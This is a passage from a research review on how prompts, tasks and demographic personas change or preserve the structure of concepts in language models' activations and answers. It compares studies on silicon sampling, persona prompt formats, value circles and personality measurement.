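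The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so the researchers set aside the nine directions that the output layer uses to tell digits apart. The other 13 directions still identified the number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. When two numbers shared their first digit, swapping their representations along these 13 directions left that digit unchanged but changed the second digit to match the other number in 77.6% of cases. The shared structure therefore contains more than the next token, although it still concerns the answer.

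### Numbers and words across tasks

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, recorded activations at the concept word itself rather than at the answer position. They put the numbers from 1 to 9 in sentences for different tasks, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity and "The number after two is three" for order. In the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the main directions of variation in one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another.

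The arrangement of the numbers nevertheless stayed much the same. After a Procrustes fit of one task's vectors to another's, the remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010 across the models tested. Shuffling the numbers raised it to between 0.077 and 0.273. In a separate analysis that allowed more general linear maps, agreement was weaker for sentences about odd, even and prime numbers.

This is good evidence that relations can persist when the task changes. But some of the stability probably comes from the words themselves, since earlier research that Hu and colleagues cite found traces of numerical order in the context-free vectors. A fair test would use those vectors as a lexical baseline.

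In a second study, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) looked at about 1,000 ordinary words. They compared each word's vector after the neutral phrase "Thinking of the following concept" with its vector after phrases about, for example, its category or sensory properties. The difference between the two vectors is the word's displacement.

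The words had much of their movement in common, although Hu and colleagues emphasize that every concept moves in its own way. The spread they report works out to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with about 90 for unrelated directions. The first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in the displacements, but principal component analysis subtracts the average displacement first, so this figure leaves out the movement the words shared. That shared movement fits with the large proportion of change that Cheng and Kriegeskorte attribute to slides.

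Some of the common movement may come from prompt length, because a longer phrase pushes the word to a later position. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) describes how to correct for this by subtracting the average displacement over many prompts and concepts.

The differences between words were partly related to meaning. Words that people rate as concrete moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words did, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Words with many close neighbors in meaning moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. These modest correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. But the displacements in one model helped to predict those in others, which would not happen if they were random.

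Hu and colleagues propose that concepts are stable because the relations between them stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each concept differently. Both can be true, as in the quarter turn above, where dog moves 2 units and hammer almost 6 but the distances between concepts stay the same. However, the consistency in this study is between different models that received the same phrase, so it doesn't directly show whether the relations within one model stay consistent when the phrase changes.

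### Prompts that rewrite the relations

A prompt can also replace one set of relations with another. In a model's activations, the days of the week normally form a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the calendar had been redefined and that only a scrambled order of the days was valid. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over many questions about each day, then compared the distances between days with those in a ring in the new order and a ring in the usual order. In the largest Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one. When the rule arranged the days as a family tree, their activations grouped by level instead of forming a ring.

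The model also used the new order in its answers. When the researchers replaced one day's activations with another's, the model always named the day that came after the replacement day, using the scrambled order if the prompt included the scrambled rule and the usual order if it didn't. This shows that the model combined the day's identity with the order set by the prompt, but not that it used the ring in its activations to do so.

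The activations still followed the usual order of the week at the name of the day, and the new order took over only later in the sentence. An experimenter who measured only at the day's name would therefore conclude that the structure was stable, even though it was completely different by the end of the sentence. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model largely kept the usual order, so a test on a small model could also miss the change.

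Changing the question while keeping the rule had a milder effect. In an experiment with a family tree of arbitrary words, David and Fomin asked 36 types of question under the same rule. The type of question accounted for 97% of the variation in where the vectors lay, but the arrangement of the words stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.70. The questions mostly moved the whole arrangement without changing the relations set by the rule. The scrambled week shows what a prompt can do to a structure, but it doesn't show what a typical change of task does, because few ordinary tasks explicitly redefine how concepts relate.

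Relations can also shift over a conversation without any such rule. Besides the role-played argument about consciousness, Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The direction that had separated factual from non-factual answers reversed. If every answer switches sides, the new arrangement could be a mirror image of the old one, with all the distances between answers unchanged.

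In a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, answers about chakras switched sides, but general science answers mostly did not. A false claim about chakras that had been on the same side as false claims about physics was now on the same side as true claims about physics. A mirror image would have kept the false claims together, so the relations between claims had changed, at least along this direction. Steering with the same vector sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. Researchers who want to use one direction to compare two prompts should first check that it separates the same things under both.

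## Simulating people with demographic personas

Researchers first gave language models demographic personas to collect survey answers without surveying anyone. Tests of concept structure now use the same prompts for a different purpose. A survey simulation works only if changing the persona shifts the model's answers in the same direction, and by as much, as answers differ between real groups.

### Silicon samples and named participants

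Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. Some kinds of people write far more of the internet than others, so a model without a persona doesn't represent any particular population. Argyle and colleagues therefore turned the backgrounds of thousands of respondents to American surveys into short first-person texts, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." GPT-3 then continued each text with an answer. If the model answers correctly for each kind of background, the simulated answers together will match those of the population that the respondents came from.

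Argyle and colleagues called a model's ability to reproduce the patterns of human groups "algorithmic fidelity" and proposed four criteria for it. People should be unable to distinguish the generated answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the respondent's background from an answer. The answers should also fit that background in form, tone and content. The last criterion, pattern correspondence, concerns structure and requires the answers to show the same relationships among ideas, demographics and behavior as human data. The researchers attributed GPT-3's human-like output to "human-like underlying concept associations". They assumed that a model contains many distributions of answers and that the background selects among them, which resembles the many-characters view of concept structure.

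In one test, GPT-3 used each respondent's background to complete a sentence about whom they had voted for in 2012, 2016 or 2020. Its answers correlated with the reported votes at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. But the backgrounds included party identification and ideology, which strongly predict how people vote. For strong partisans the correlations were 0.99 or higher, while for independents they were 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02.

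The main test of pattern correspondence used 12 survey questions. GPT-3 was given a respondent's real answers to 11 of them and predicted the twelfth. For each pair of questions, Argyle and colleagues computed Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the answers to two multiple-choice questions are associated. The simulated values were close to the human ones, with a mean difference of −0.026. However, each simulated value relates GPT-3's answers on one question to people's real answers on another, so half of the data behind the simulated structure came from people.

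Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated this test on 500 of the respondents with 66 combinations of model, sampling settings, prompt style and amount of background. In the 53 combinations with usable output, the correlation between the human and simulated values ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original GPT-3 data gave 0.72. Some combinations yielded very few complete answers, but the range was still 0.23 to 0.78 among those with at least 100 respondents. Newer models did no better than older ones. The original result was therefore not a chance finding, but it applies to one setup rather than to language models in general. Researchers who already have human data can use it to choose a good setup. The one that Cummins chose using half of the respondents gave a correlation of 0.88 on that half and 0.80 on the other.

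*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) uses a more recent model, GPT 5.4, and compares the relations in simulated and human data by geometric and Procrustes analysis. Both the fast and the slow method of generating respondents produced samples that diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) simulated whole experiments, which they called Turing experiments. The simulated participants differed only in title and surname, with "Mr." and "Ms." combined with 500 surnames from five racial groups. The example prompt features a "Ms. Olson", a name that also appears in Ogg and colleagues' similarity experiment. In the first three experiments, the largest model reproduced classic findings on fairness, grammar and obedience. In the fairness experiment, participants accepted or rejected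 a share of $10. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Studies of people have also found gender differences in this game, but not consistently.

In the fourth experiment, simulated participants estimated obscure quantities that people usually get wrong. In several newer models, most of them gave the exact answer, including 660 degrees Celsius for the melting point of aluminum. Changing a participant's name thus had a large effect on decisions about money and almost none on factual answers.

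### Whose opinions a persona brings out

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 survey questions. For a question with K ordered answers, they scored the match as

$$s(p,q)=1-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big|\sum_{j\le k}(p_j-q_j)\Big|$$

where p is the share of probability that the model gives to each answer and q is the share of people in the group who chose it. If everyone in the group chose the first of five answers and the model always chose the second, the score would be 0.75. If the model always chose the fifth, it would be 0.

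Santurkar and colleagues found that, without a persona, most of the models they tested were about as far from general American opinion as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. They then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models moved closer to each group's opinions, but only modestly and by about the same amount for every group, so a model that had matched some groups better than others still did. The score overstates even these gains, because it used whichever of three prompt formats worked best for each question.

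### Formats and cues

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers and finds that persona prompts differ mainly in the format that introduces the role and the cue that conveys the demographic attributes. Three formats and three cues make nine types of prompt.

| Format | Name | Explicit label | Structured profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "You are Ms. Garcia" | "You are a Hispanic woman" | "You are a person of race Hispanic and gender female" |
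| Third person | "Think of Ms. Garcia" | "Think of a Hispanic woman" | "Think of a person of race Hispanic and gender female" |
| Interview | An interviewee gives her name | An interviewee describes herself as a Hispanic woman | An interviewee states her race and gender, one category at a time |

Lutz and colleagues tested all nine types on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of race and gender. The researchers measured stereotyping partly by counting words that a model used significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black women. Names and the interview format reduced the number of such words in every model. They also nearly eliminated non-English responses to the English prompts, which otherwise made up as much as 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas.

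The models also answered 100 of Santurkar and colleagues' survey questions as members of eight of the groups. Prompt type mattered less here. In the most accurate model, OLMo-2-7B, the average distance from the real group's answers was 0.12 when an interview contained a label or profile and 0.14 for the other seven types, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Names therefore made this model's texts less stereotyped without bringing its opinions closer to the group's. Names may convey less about the group. The models sometimes mistook surnames common among Black Americans for French ones, and a model that doesn't connect a name with a group is less likely to produce that group's stereotype.

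In these prompts the model plays the person. Other prompts instead present the person as the user, and the model answers as an assistant to that person. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues of this second kind. Four gave either a name typical of the group or an explicit statement of age, gender or race, in either the user's message or the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). The other two were earlier conversations written by real members of the group and earlier conversations written by a language model. Seven models gave advice, checked medical claims and wrote about political issues for ten personas.

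Answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, but this is weak evidence that the choice of cue hardly matters. The correlations cover many models and questions, which differ much more than the personas do, and these larger differences keep the correlations high, just as a split between animals and tools does. Weeber and colleagues also tested whether the answers differed between groups, in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in one combination with names in the system prompt, in nine with real conversations, and in 20 with explicit statements by the user. On two of the tasks, the difference between Black and white users often went in opposite directions under explicit statements and conversation histories.

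A persona can also change traits that the prompt doesn't mention. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (*Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, 2025) assigned models occupations, personalities, moods and political views, and found that a model assigned one trait often expressed others consistently, partly through stereotypes. If demographic labels work the same way, a change in concept structure under the persona "a 70-year-old woman" may come from an income or religion that the model assumes.

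### Outsiders' views and missing variety

Language models learn about a demographic group partly from what outsiders write about it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests whether persona answers sound more like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them. It compares free-text answers from 3,200 people, some answering as themselves and some as a member of another group, with answers from four models prompted with 16 identities.

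When asked what life is like for a member of the group, the models answering as a white person were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The same was true in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. For example, GPT-4 mentioned the persona's poor eyesight when asked about immigration. In tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, identities changed the answers little and the models' answers were no longer closer to the outsiders' imitations.

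The models also gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and measure. On a five-point summary of each answer, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only about three points. Raising GPT-4's sampling temperature didn't solve this, because the text became incoherent before its meaning became as varied as that of people's answers. Using typical names instead of identity labels brought the models' answers for Black men and women closer to those of real members of these groups, with some exceptions.

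Wang and colleagues ran these models in 2023, but newer ones still show too little variety. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) matched 14,000 Europeans one by one with simulated respondents from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each persona listed one person's attributes, including country and personal values, and the model answered 15 attitude questions that the person had also answered. The attributes explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

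Suchecki and Florès also estimated the average answer of people with each profile. The simulated answers correlated with this average at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with only 0.44 for real people's answers. But they correlated with the actual person's answers at just 0.28 and 0.26. The models were giving the typical answer for a profile, which real people with that profile often don't give. Repeated runs hardly helped, producing only 12% of the variation that the attributes leave unexplained in people. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model correctly described a distribution as 70% A and 30% B but chose A in all 200 separate calls.

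Missing variety distorts structure as well as individual answers. Suppose a respondent's attributes determine 20% of the variance in the answers to two questions, these determined parts correlate at 0.8, and the rest is unrelated. The two answers will then correlate at 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If the attributes determine 70% of the variance, the correlation is 0.56, although the model has the relation between attributes and answers exactly right. Suchecki and Florès measured the overall effect with the participation ratio,

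$$\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

where each λ is the variance along one of the independent directions in which answers differ. With 15 questions, the ratio is 15 if all directions matter equally and 1 if a single direction accounts for everything. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

This matters most for structures that researchers compute across simulated respondents, such as correlations among questionnaire items. A table of similarity ratings from one persona doesn't depend on variation between people in the same way. The ratings can still be too typical of the group, because a real 70-year-old woman will have some unusual opinions about which animals are alike.

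### Which groups a persona helps

Giving a model a demographic persona can make its answers less like those of the group the persona names. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale, with and without a demographic profile. They used Santurkar and colleagues' score to compare both sets of answers with those of human annotators from the group. Each text had only about six human ratings, so a group's distribution for a single text is rough, but the averages cover more than 7,000 texts.

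A profile improved ten of the eleven base models, which had learned only to predict text. Among the twelve models with further training to follow instructions, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. Their average change was close to zero, but profiles brought them closer to white annotators and to men, and moved them away from women, Asian annotators and, most of all, Black annotators. The score for Black annotators fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. A fall of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction.

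The shifts suggest that the profiles triggered stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but a Black profile raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were 0.003 above average, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave below-average politeness ratings, but an Asian profile raised the models' politeness ratings.

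The politeness results also show how a persona can improve accuracy for the wrong reason. Without a profile, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did. Most profiles raised the ratings and so improved the score, but only 5 of 11 moved them in the direction that the group's ratings differed from other people's. An experimenter who checks only whether a persona brings the model closer to a group could mistake this general correction for knowledge of the group.

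### The case for simulation

Defenders of simulation can reply that most research needs averages, not predictions about individuals. Cummins cites a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects of 476 treatments correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The model's predicted effects were too large on average. These results are compatible with the poor results for individuals, because if a model gives the typical answer for each profile, averages over many people can be accurate even when most individual answers are wrong.

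Richer profiles may help somewhat. Suchecki and Florès describe 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, who built "digital twins" from large amounts of data about each person. The extra detail captured more of the relative differences between people, but the correlation with individual answers still averaged only about 0.2. Training models on survey data looks more promising for reproducing whole distributions of answers, and Cummins mentions two groups of researchers who did this and found a close match to people's answers. Such a model may suit simulation, but testing it would measure the stability of the retrained model, not the original.

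Some failures may also come from noisy human data. In another experiment, Cummins compared simulated and human correlations between two psychological scales that 85 people had answered. Simulated correlations typically differed from the correlation in half of the human sample by 0.26, while the correlation in the other half differed from it by 0.24. The setup that beat the human benchmark most often included no demographic information.

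### Opposite aims

A simulation of demographic groups should reproduce the differences between them, while a claim about the model's own concept structure requires some relations to stay the same whichever group the prompt names. Suppose two real groups relate a set of concepts differently, but the model relates them the same way under both personas. This result counts against the simulation but supports the claim about the model's own structure.

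| Real groups | Model under the two personas | As a simulation | For a structure independent of persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Accurate | Weak support |
| Same | Different | Inaccurate | Evidence against |
| Different | Same | Inaccurate | Stronger support |
| Different | Different in the same way | Accurate | Evidence against |

The support in the first row is weak because a model that simulated each group accurately would produce the same result, whether or not it had a core structure of its own. For example, if young and old people both consider dogs closer to wolves than to hammers, an accurate simulator will show that relation under both personas. Relations on which the real groups disagree provide a better test, since an accurate simulator would change its answers between personas and a model with one fixed structure would not. Experimenters therefore need human data from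 both groups to identify these relations, even if simulating people is not their goal.

The third row is evidence of stability only if the persona affected the model. A name in the system prompt made a significant difference in only 1 of Weeber and colleagues' 24 combinations, so a test that used only a name would probably find almost any structure stable. The persona should at least change some answers that ought to depend on it, such as whom the person voted for.

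Most of the evidence on how accurately models simulate people also concerns individual answers and averages, which can shift while the concept structure stays the same. Inaccurate simulation is therefore not in itself evidence that the structure is unstable.

The two aims also call for different prompts. Lutz and colleagues recommend interviews and, with some caution, names, because these produce fewer stereotypes. An experimenter testing whether a structure survives a persona should also include explicit labels, because they are stronger cues and make the test more demanding.

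## How personas affect the structure in a model's answers

To test a persona's effect, experimenters keep the concepts and the task the same and change only who the model is supposed to be. The most direct evidence comes from similarity ratings of everyday objects, where changing the persona's name made little difference. Results for personality and values are harder to interpret because researchers usually compute their structure across many simulated people instead of within one persona.

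### Names and the similarity of objects

Ogg and colleagues created 24 simulated participants for each model by combining three titles (Ms., Mr. and Dr.) with eight surnames, including Olson, Garcia, Nguyen and Jeanbaptiste. Each prompt addressed the model by one of these names and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how related two words were. Every participant rated all pairs of the 67 objects in both orders.

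GPT-5-mini's average ratings were the closest to people's, followed by those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer and larger models usually matched people's ratings more closely, but the full-size GPT-5.2 matched them less closely than GPT-5-mini.

The models that matched people's average ratings well did not reproduce the variation between people. Ogg and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the word pairs rather than from differences between raters or chance. It was 0.49 for people and about 0.95 for GPT-5-mini, so names, random sampling and any other differences between GPT-5-mini participants together accounted for only about 5% of the variance. GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma-7b model came closer to the human figure, but their average ratings were less like people's, so much of their variation was probably noise.

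### Ratings with and without a name

The researchers also repeated the experiment without any titles or surnames. These are the correlations with people's ratings for eight of the eleven models they compared:

| Model | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.456 | 0.521 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o | 0.740 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.774 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.706 | 0.738 |
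| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.662 | 0.696 |
| Llama-4 | 0.712 | 0.721 |

Ten of the eleven models matched people slightly better without names, and the median change was 0.01. Results at different sampling temperatures give a rough estimate of the noise for two models. GPT-4's correlation varied by 0.012 across four temperatures, and removing names changed it by the same amount. GPT-3.5's correlation varied by 0.013, but removing names changed it by 0.065, so names clearly affected that model.

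Ratings made with and without names could agree similarly well with people's ratings and still differ from each other. For GPT-5-mini, the correlation between the two sets could be anything from 0.20 to 1. The agreement among simulated participants is more informative. If different names produced different structures, participants with different names would agree less than repeated runs without names. For GPT-5-mini, the intraclass correlation was 0.946 with names and 0.948 without. The gap was wider for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.945 with names and 0.980 without) and Llama-4 (0.928 and 0.970), but differences between names could still explain only a few percent of the variance. This comparison would not detect a change that every name caused equally.

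Presenting the concepts as pictures instead of words had a larger effect. GPT-5-mini's ratings of the words correlated with its ratings of pictures of the same objects at 0.478 for one set of pictures and 0.625 for another, though noise in the picture ratings may explain part of the drop.

The experiment is good evidence that a name alone leaves the similarity of concrete objects mostly intact, but it provides little evidence about stronger cues or more contested concepts. Ogg and colleagues had no record of the sex of the eight human raters, so nobody can tell from these data whether "Ms. Olson" should have rated anything differently from "Mr. Olson".

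For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's content filter blocked some questions about pineapples, women and cows when the persona's surname was Kim, Nguyen or Jeanbaptiste. The researchers skipped those trials instead of filling in a default rating, which could have created a false difference between ethnic groups.

### Question order and personality

Yuan had GPT-4o answer a 50-item personality test as American and Chinese-American personas, with the questions in different orders. The test measures five broad traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. From each completed test, Yuan took the trait scores and a matrix of correlations among the answers.

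Randomizing the question order reduced performance based on trait scores by 21%. Performance based on correlation patterns fell by 42% when question orders did not match, but recovered to 84% when the order was shared, compared with 76% for trait scores. Yuan's abstract does not define these percentages. They are probably accuracies in telling the two personas apart. If so, correlation patterns carry more information about the persona than trait scores do when the question order is the same.

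Yuan concludes that the correlation patterns are not intrinsic to a persona. However, the method might cause some of the collapse. A completed test has only one answer per item, so correlating two traits within it requires pairing their items. Suppose the answers to three extraversion items are 5, 3 and 1, and the answers to three agreeableness items are 4, 3 and 2. Paired in that order, they have a correlation of 1. If a new question order puts the agreeableness answers in the order 2, 4, 3, the correlation becomes −0.5, although no answer has changed. Researchers can rule this out by pairing the same items whatever order the model saw them in.

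The result comes from one model, one test and two personas, so we also can't tell from it how common the pattern is. Still, it shows that experimenters should use the same set of question orders for every persona.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) found that question order affects models' answers. They gave open models two personality questionnaires in 250 different orders, asking one question at a time and keeping the earlier answers in the conversation. The temperature was zero, so random sampling could not explain the variation. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. In separate runs at a higher temperature, reasoning before answering usually increased the spread.

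The personas in this study were a helpful assistant, a teacher, a Buddhist monk and people with psychiatric diagnoses, so the results may not apply to personas defined by age or race. Answers varied less under the monk persona than under the assistant persona, and more under the schizophrenia persona. Tosato and colleagues measured the spread of individual answers, not the correlations among them, but a change in spread affects any comparison of structures. If a similarity matrix has a reliability of 0.9 without a persona and 0.6 with one, the expected correlation between the two matrices is at most about 0.73, even if the persona leaves the structure unchanged. An observed correlation of 0.70 would then be weak evidence that the persona changed the structure. Experimenters therefore need a separate reliability estimate for each persona.

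### The circle of human values

A model's answers about values can be compared with a well-established human structure. In psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, basic values form a circle. Neighboring values, such as self-direction (independence and creativity) and stimulation (novelty), have compatible aims, so people who care more about one tend to care more about the other. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict.

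Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, tested whether simulated people reproduce this circle. Six models answered a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, in 300 runs for each type of prompt. The researchers computed how the values correlated across runs and turned the correlations into a two-dimensional map. They then used the Procrustes method to compare the map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The table gives the remaining mismatch at a temperature of 0.7, where 0 is a perfect match:

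| Model | No persona | Demographic details | Name | Assigned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The demographic prompt gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby. The last type of prompt told the model to answer as a person who cares about one thing, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Answers to this last type came closest to the human circle in every model but one. The average importance of the values depended much less on the prompt. For many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of the values correlated with the human ranking at more than 0.8.

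The correlations depend on the prompt because they require respondents who differ from one another in the right ways. Without a persona, the runs were nearly identical or internally inconsistent. With an assigned value, the model also rated neighboring values highly and opposite ones low, and its scores followed roughly a sine wave around the circle. This is enough to produce the human structure. If a respondent's main value lies at angle θ, the score for a value at angle φ is roughly cos(φ − θ). For respondents spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values is

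$$\frac{\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\cos(\varphi_1-\theta)\cos(\varphi_2-\theta)\,d\theta}{1/2}=\cos(\varphi_1-\varphi_2)$$

With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbors are 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart don't correlate, and opposite values correlate at −1.

A model that has learned which values go together can therefore produce the circle when the simulated people differ in their values but fail to produce it when they differ mainly in their hobbies. The poor match under some demographic prompts doesn't show that those personas rearranged the model's values.

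The mix of simulated people also affects how closely a model's answers match the human structure. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, assigned ten values to seven models and scored similarity to the human map from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.79 when all ten values were equally common. For the same models, it rose to 0.83 when runs without an assigned value made up 53% of the sample, to represent people with no dominant value.

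Other researchers study attitudes in simulated populations with a realistic demographic mix. Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared correlations among 52 attitude items in 28 models with those in a large American survey and concluded, as their title states, that *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes averaging the answers within each demographic subgroup and correlating the averages, so that the correlations depend less on variation between individuals.

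None of these comparisons isolates the effect of one persona on the value circle, because each map combines many kinds of simulated people. An experimenter could isolate the effect of age by assigning each of the 19 values to a simulated 20-year-old and a simulated 70-year-old, then comparing the maps for the two ages. Both groups would contain the same variation in values, so a difference between the maps larger than the noise floor would be due to age.

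### Questionnaires and realistic replies

The value circle is harder to find in text that a model writes. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) counted value-related words in ChatGPT's output. When the prompts contained definitions of the values, one dimension of the resulting map matched the theory well, with a congruence of 0.92, but the other reached only 0.43.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with the probabilities that models give to realistic replies. It used 104 real questions and dilemmas, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, people had rated how much each reply resembled their own thinking and filled in values and personality questionnaires. A reply counted as expressing a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with people's scores on that value.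 A model's score for the value was the average log-probability it gave those replies.

On a 40-item values questionnaire, the eight models gave similar answers to items about the same value. Grouping items by value explained 53% of the variance in scores, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the realistic replies, the same grouping explained about 4%, no more than chance. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the transparent wording of the questionnaire items. When they asked the models whether an item measured a given value or trait, average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was between 0.68 and 0.84 for the questionnaires, but only 0.10 for the realistic replies. A model can therefore answer questionnaire items consistently by recognizing what they measure. But the probability a model assigns to a whole reply also depends on the reply's length and wording, which could hide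 a real pattern.

The persona experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the same replies with and without a persona. Seven models took on eight demographic personas. For each one, the researchers compared the shift in the model's value profile with the corresponding difference between groups in the European Social Survey. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two:

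| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Realistic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.67 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.69 | −0.68 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |

On the questionnaire, most personas moved the models in the same direction as the real group, but much too far. The average shift was 0.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for people. For realistic replies, the shifts did not match those of the real groups, with an average similarity of −0.03. Song and colleagues conclude that personas left the probabilities of these replies unchanged, but their results show an average shift of 0.37 standard deviations.

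The shifts that Song and colleagues call incoherent may follow a pattern. In the table, each pair of opposite personas has one negative and one positive value, often of similar size. If the survey differences for men and women point in opposite directions, a model that shifts the same way under both personas will match one group and mismatch the other. The table would look like this if the models reacted mostly to being given a persona, regardless of which one. Experimenters could test this by subtracting the average shift across all personas from each persona's shift and comparing what remains with the survey.

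These persona results concern the relative importance of values, not the correlations among them. Even so, they show that a persona's effect on questionnaire answers does not always carry over to the replies a model would give to users.

### What a role changes and what it leaves

A persona can also affect some parts of a single response more than others. In *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026) showed 50 city scenes to two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma4. For each scene, the models wrote a caption, chose descriptive tags from a list of 593, rated how positive the scene was and justified the rating. They did this under 24 personas that combined gender, economic status, political orientation and personality, with 50 runs per persona.

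Captions from different personas were almost as similar as captions from separate runs with the same persona. The difference was 2% of the within-persona similarity for Qwen3-VL and 4% for Gemma4. For justifications, the difference was 15% and 30%, respectively, and for tags it was between those for captions and justifications. Economic status had the largest effect on the justifications, while gender had almost none.

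Part of the gap between the captions and the justifications comes from the prompt, which told the models to write the captions independently of the persona and the justifications in the persona's voice. The gap alone therefore does not show that a persona changes how a model interprets a scene but not what it identifies there. The justifications may also repeat words from the persona description, which would make texts from the same persona look more alike. The tags are better evidence of a change in content, because the models had to choose them from a fixed list.

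da Silva and colleagues compared descriptions of the same image under different personas. To test concept structure, an experimenter would also need to measure which images each persona treats as alike. Two personas could describe every street in different words and still group the same streets together.

In medicine, a role can change a model's vocabulary much more than its decisions. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the records of 100 patients with gastrointestinal cancer. A hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who agree on treatment, had already recommended a treatment for each patient. GPT-5 made its own recommendations as a surgeon, as a medical oncologist and as a radiation oncologist. Reviewers then sorted the answers into nine categories, such as surgery or drug treatment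 affecting the whole body.

Between 94% and 99% of the answers contained content typical of the assigned specialty. But all three roles led to the same category of treatment in 72 of the 100 cases, and the answers for each role agreed with the tumour board in 78% to 84% of cases. The answers for the surgeon persona included treatment decisions that belonged to another specialty in 61% of cases.

When a single prompt asked GPT-5 to reason as each specialist in turn before reaching a consensus, the three specialists' texts became much more distinct, but agreement with the tumour board was still only 82%. The difference between the texts was therefore a poor indicator of decision quality.

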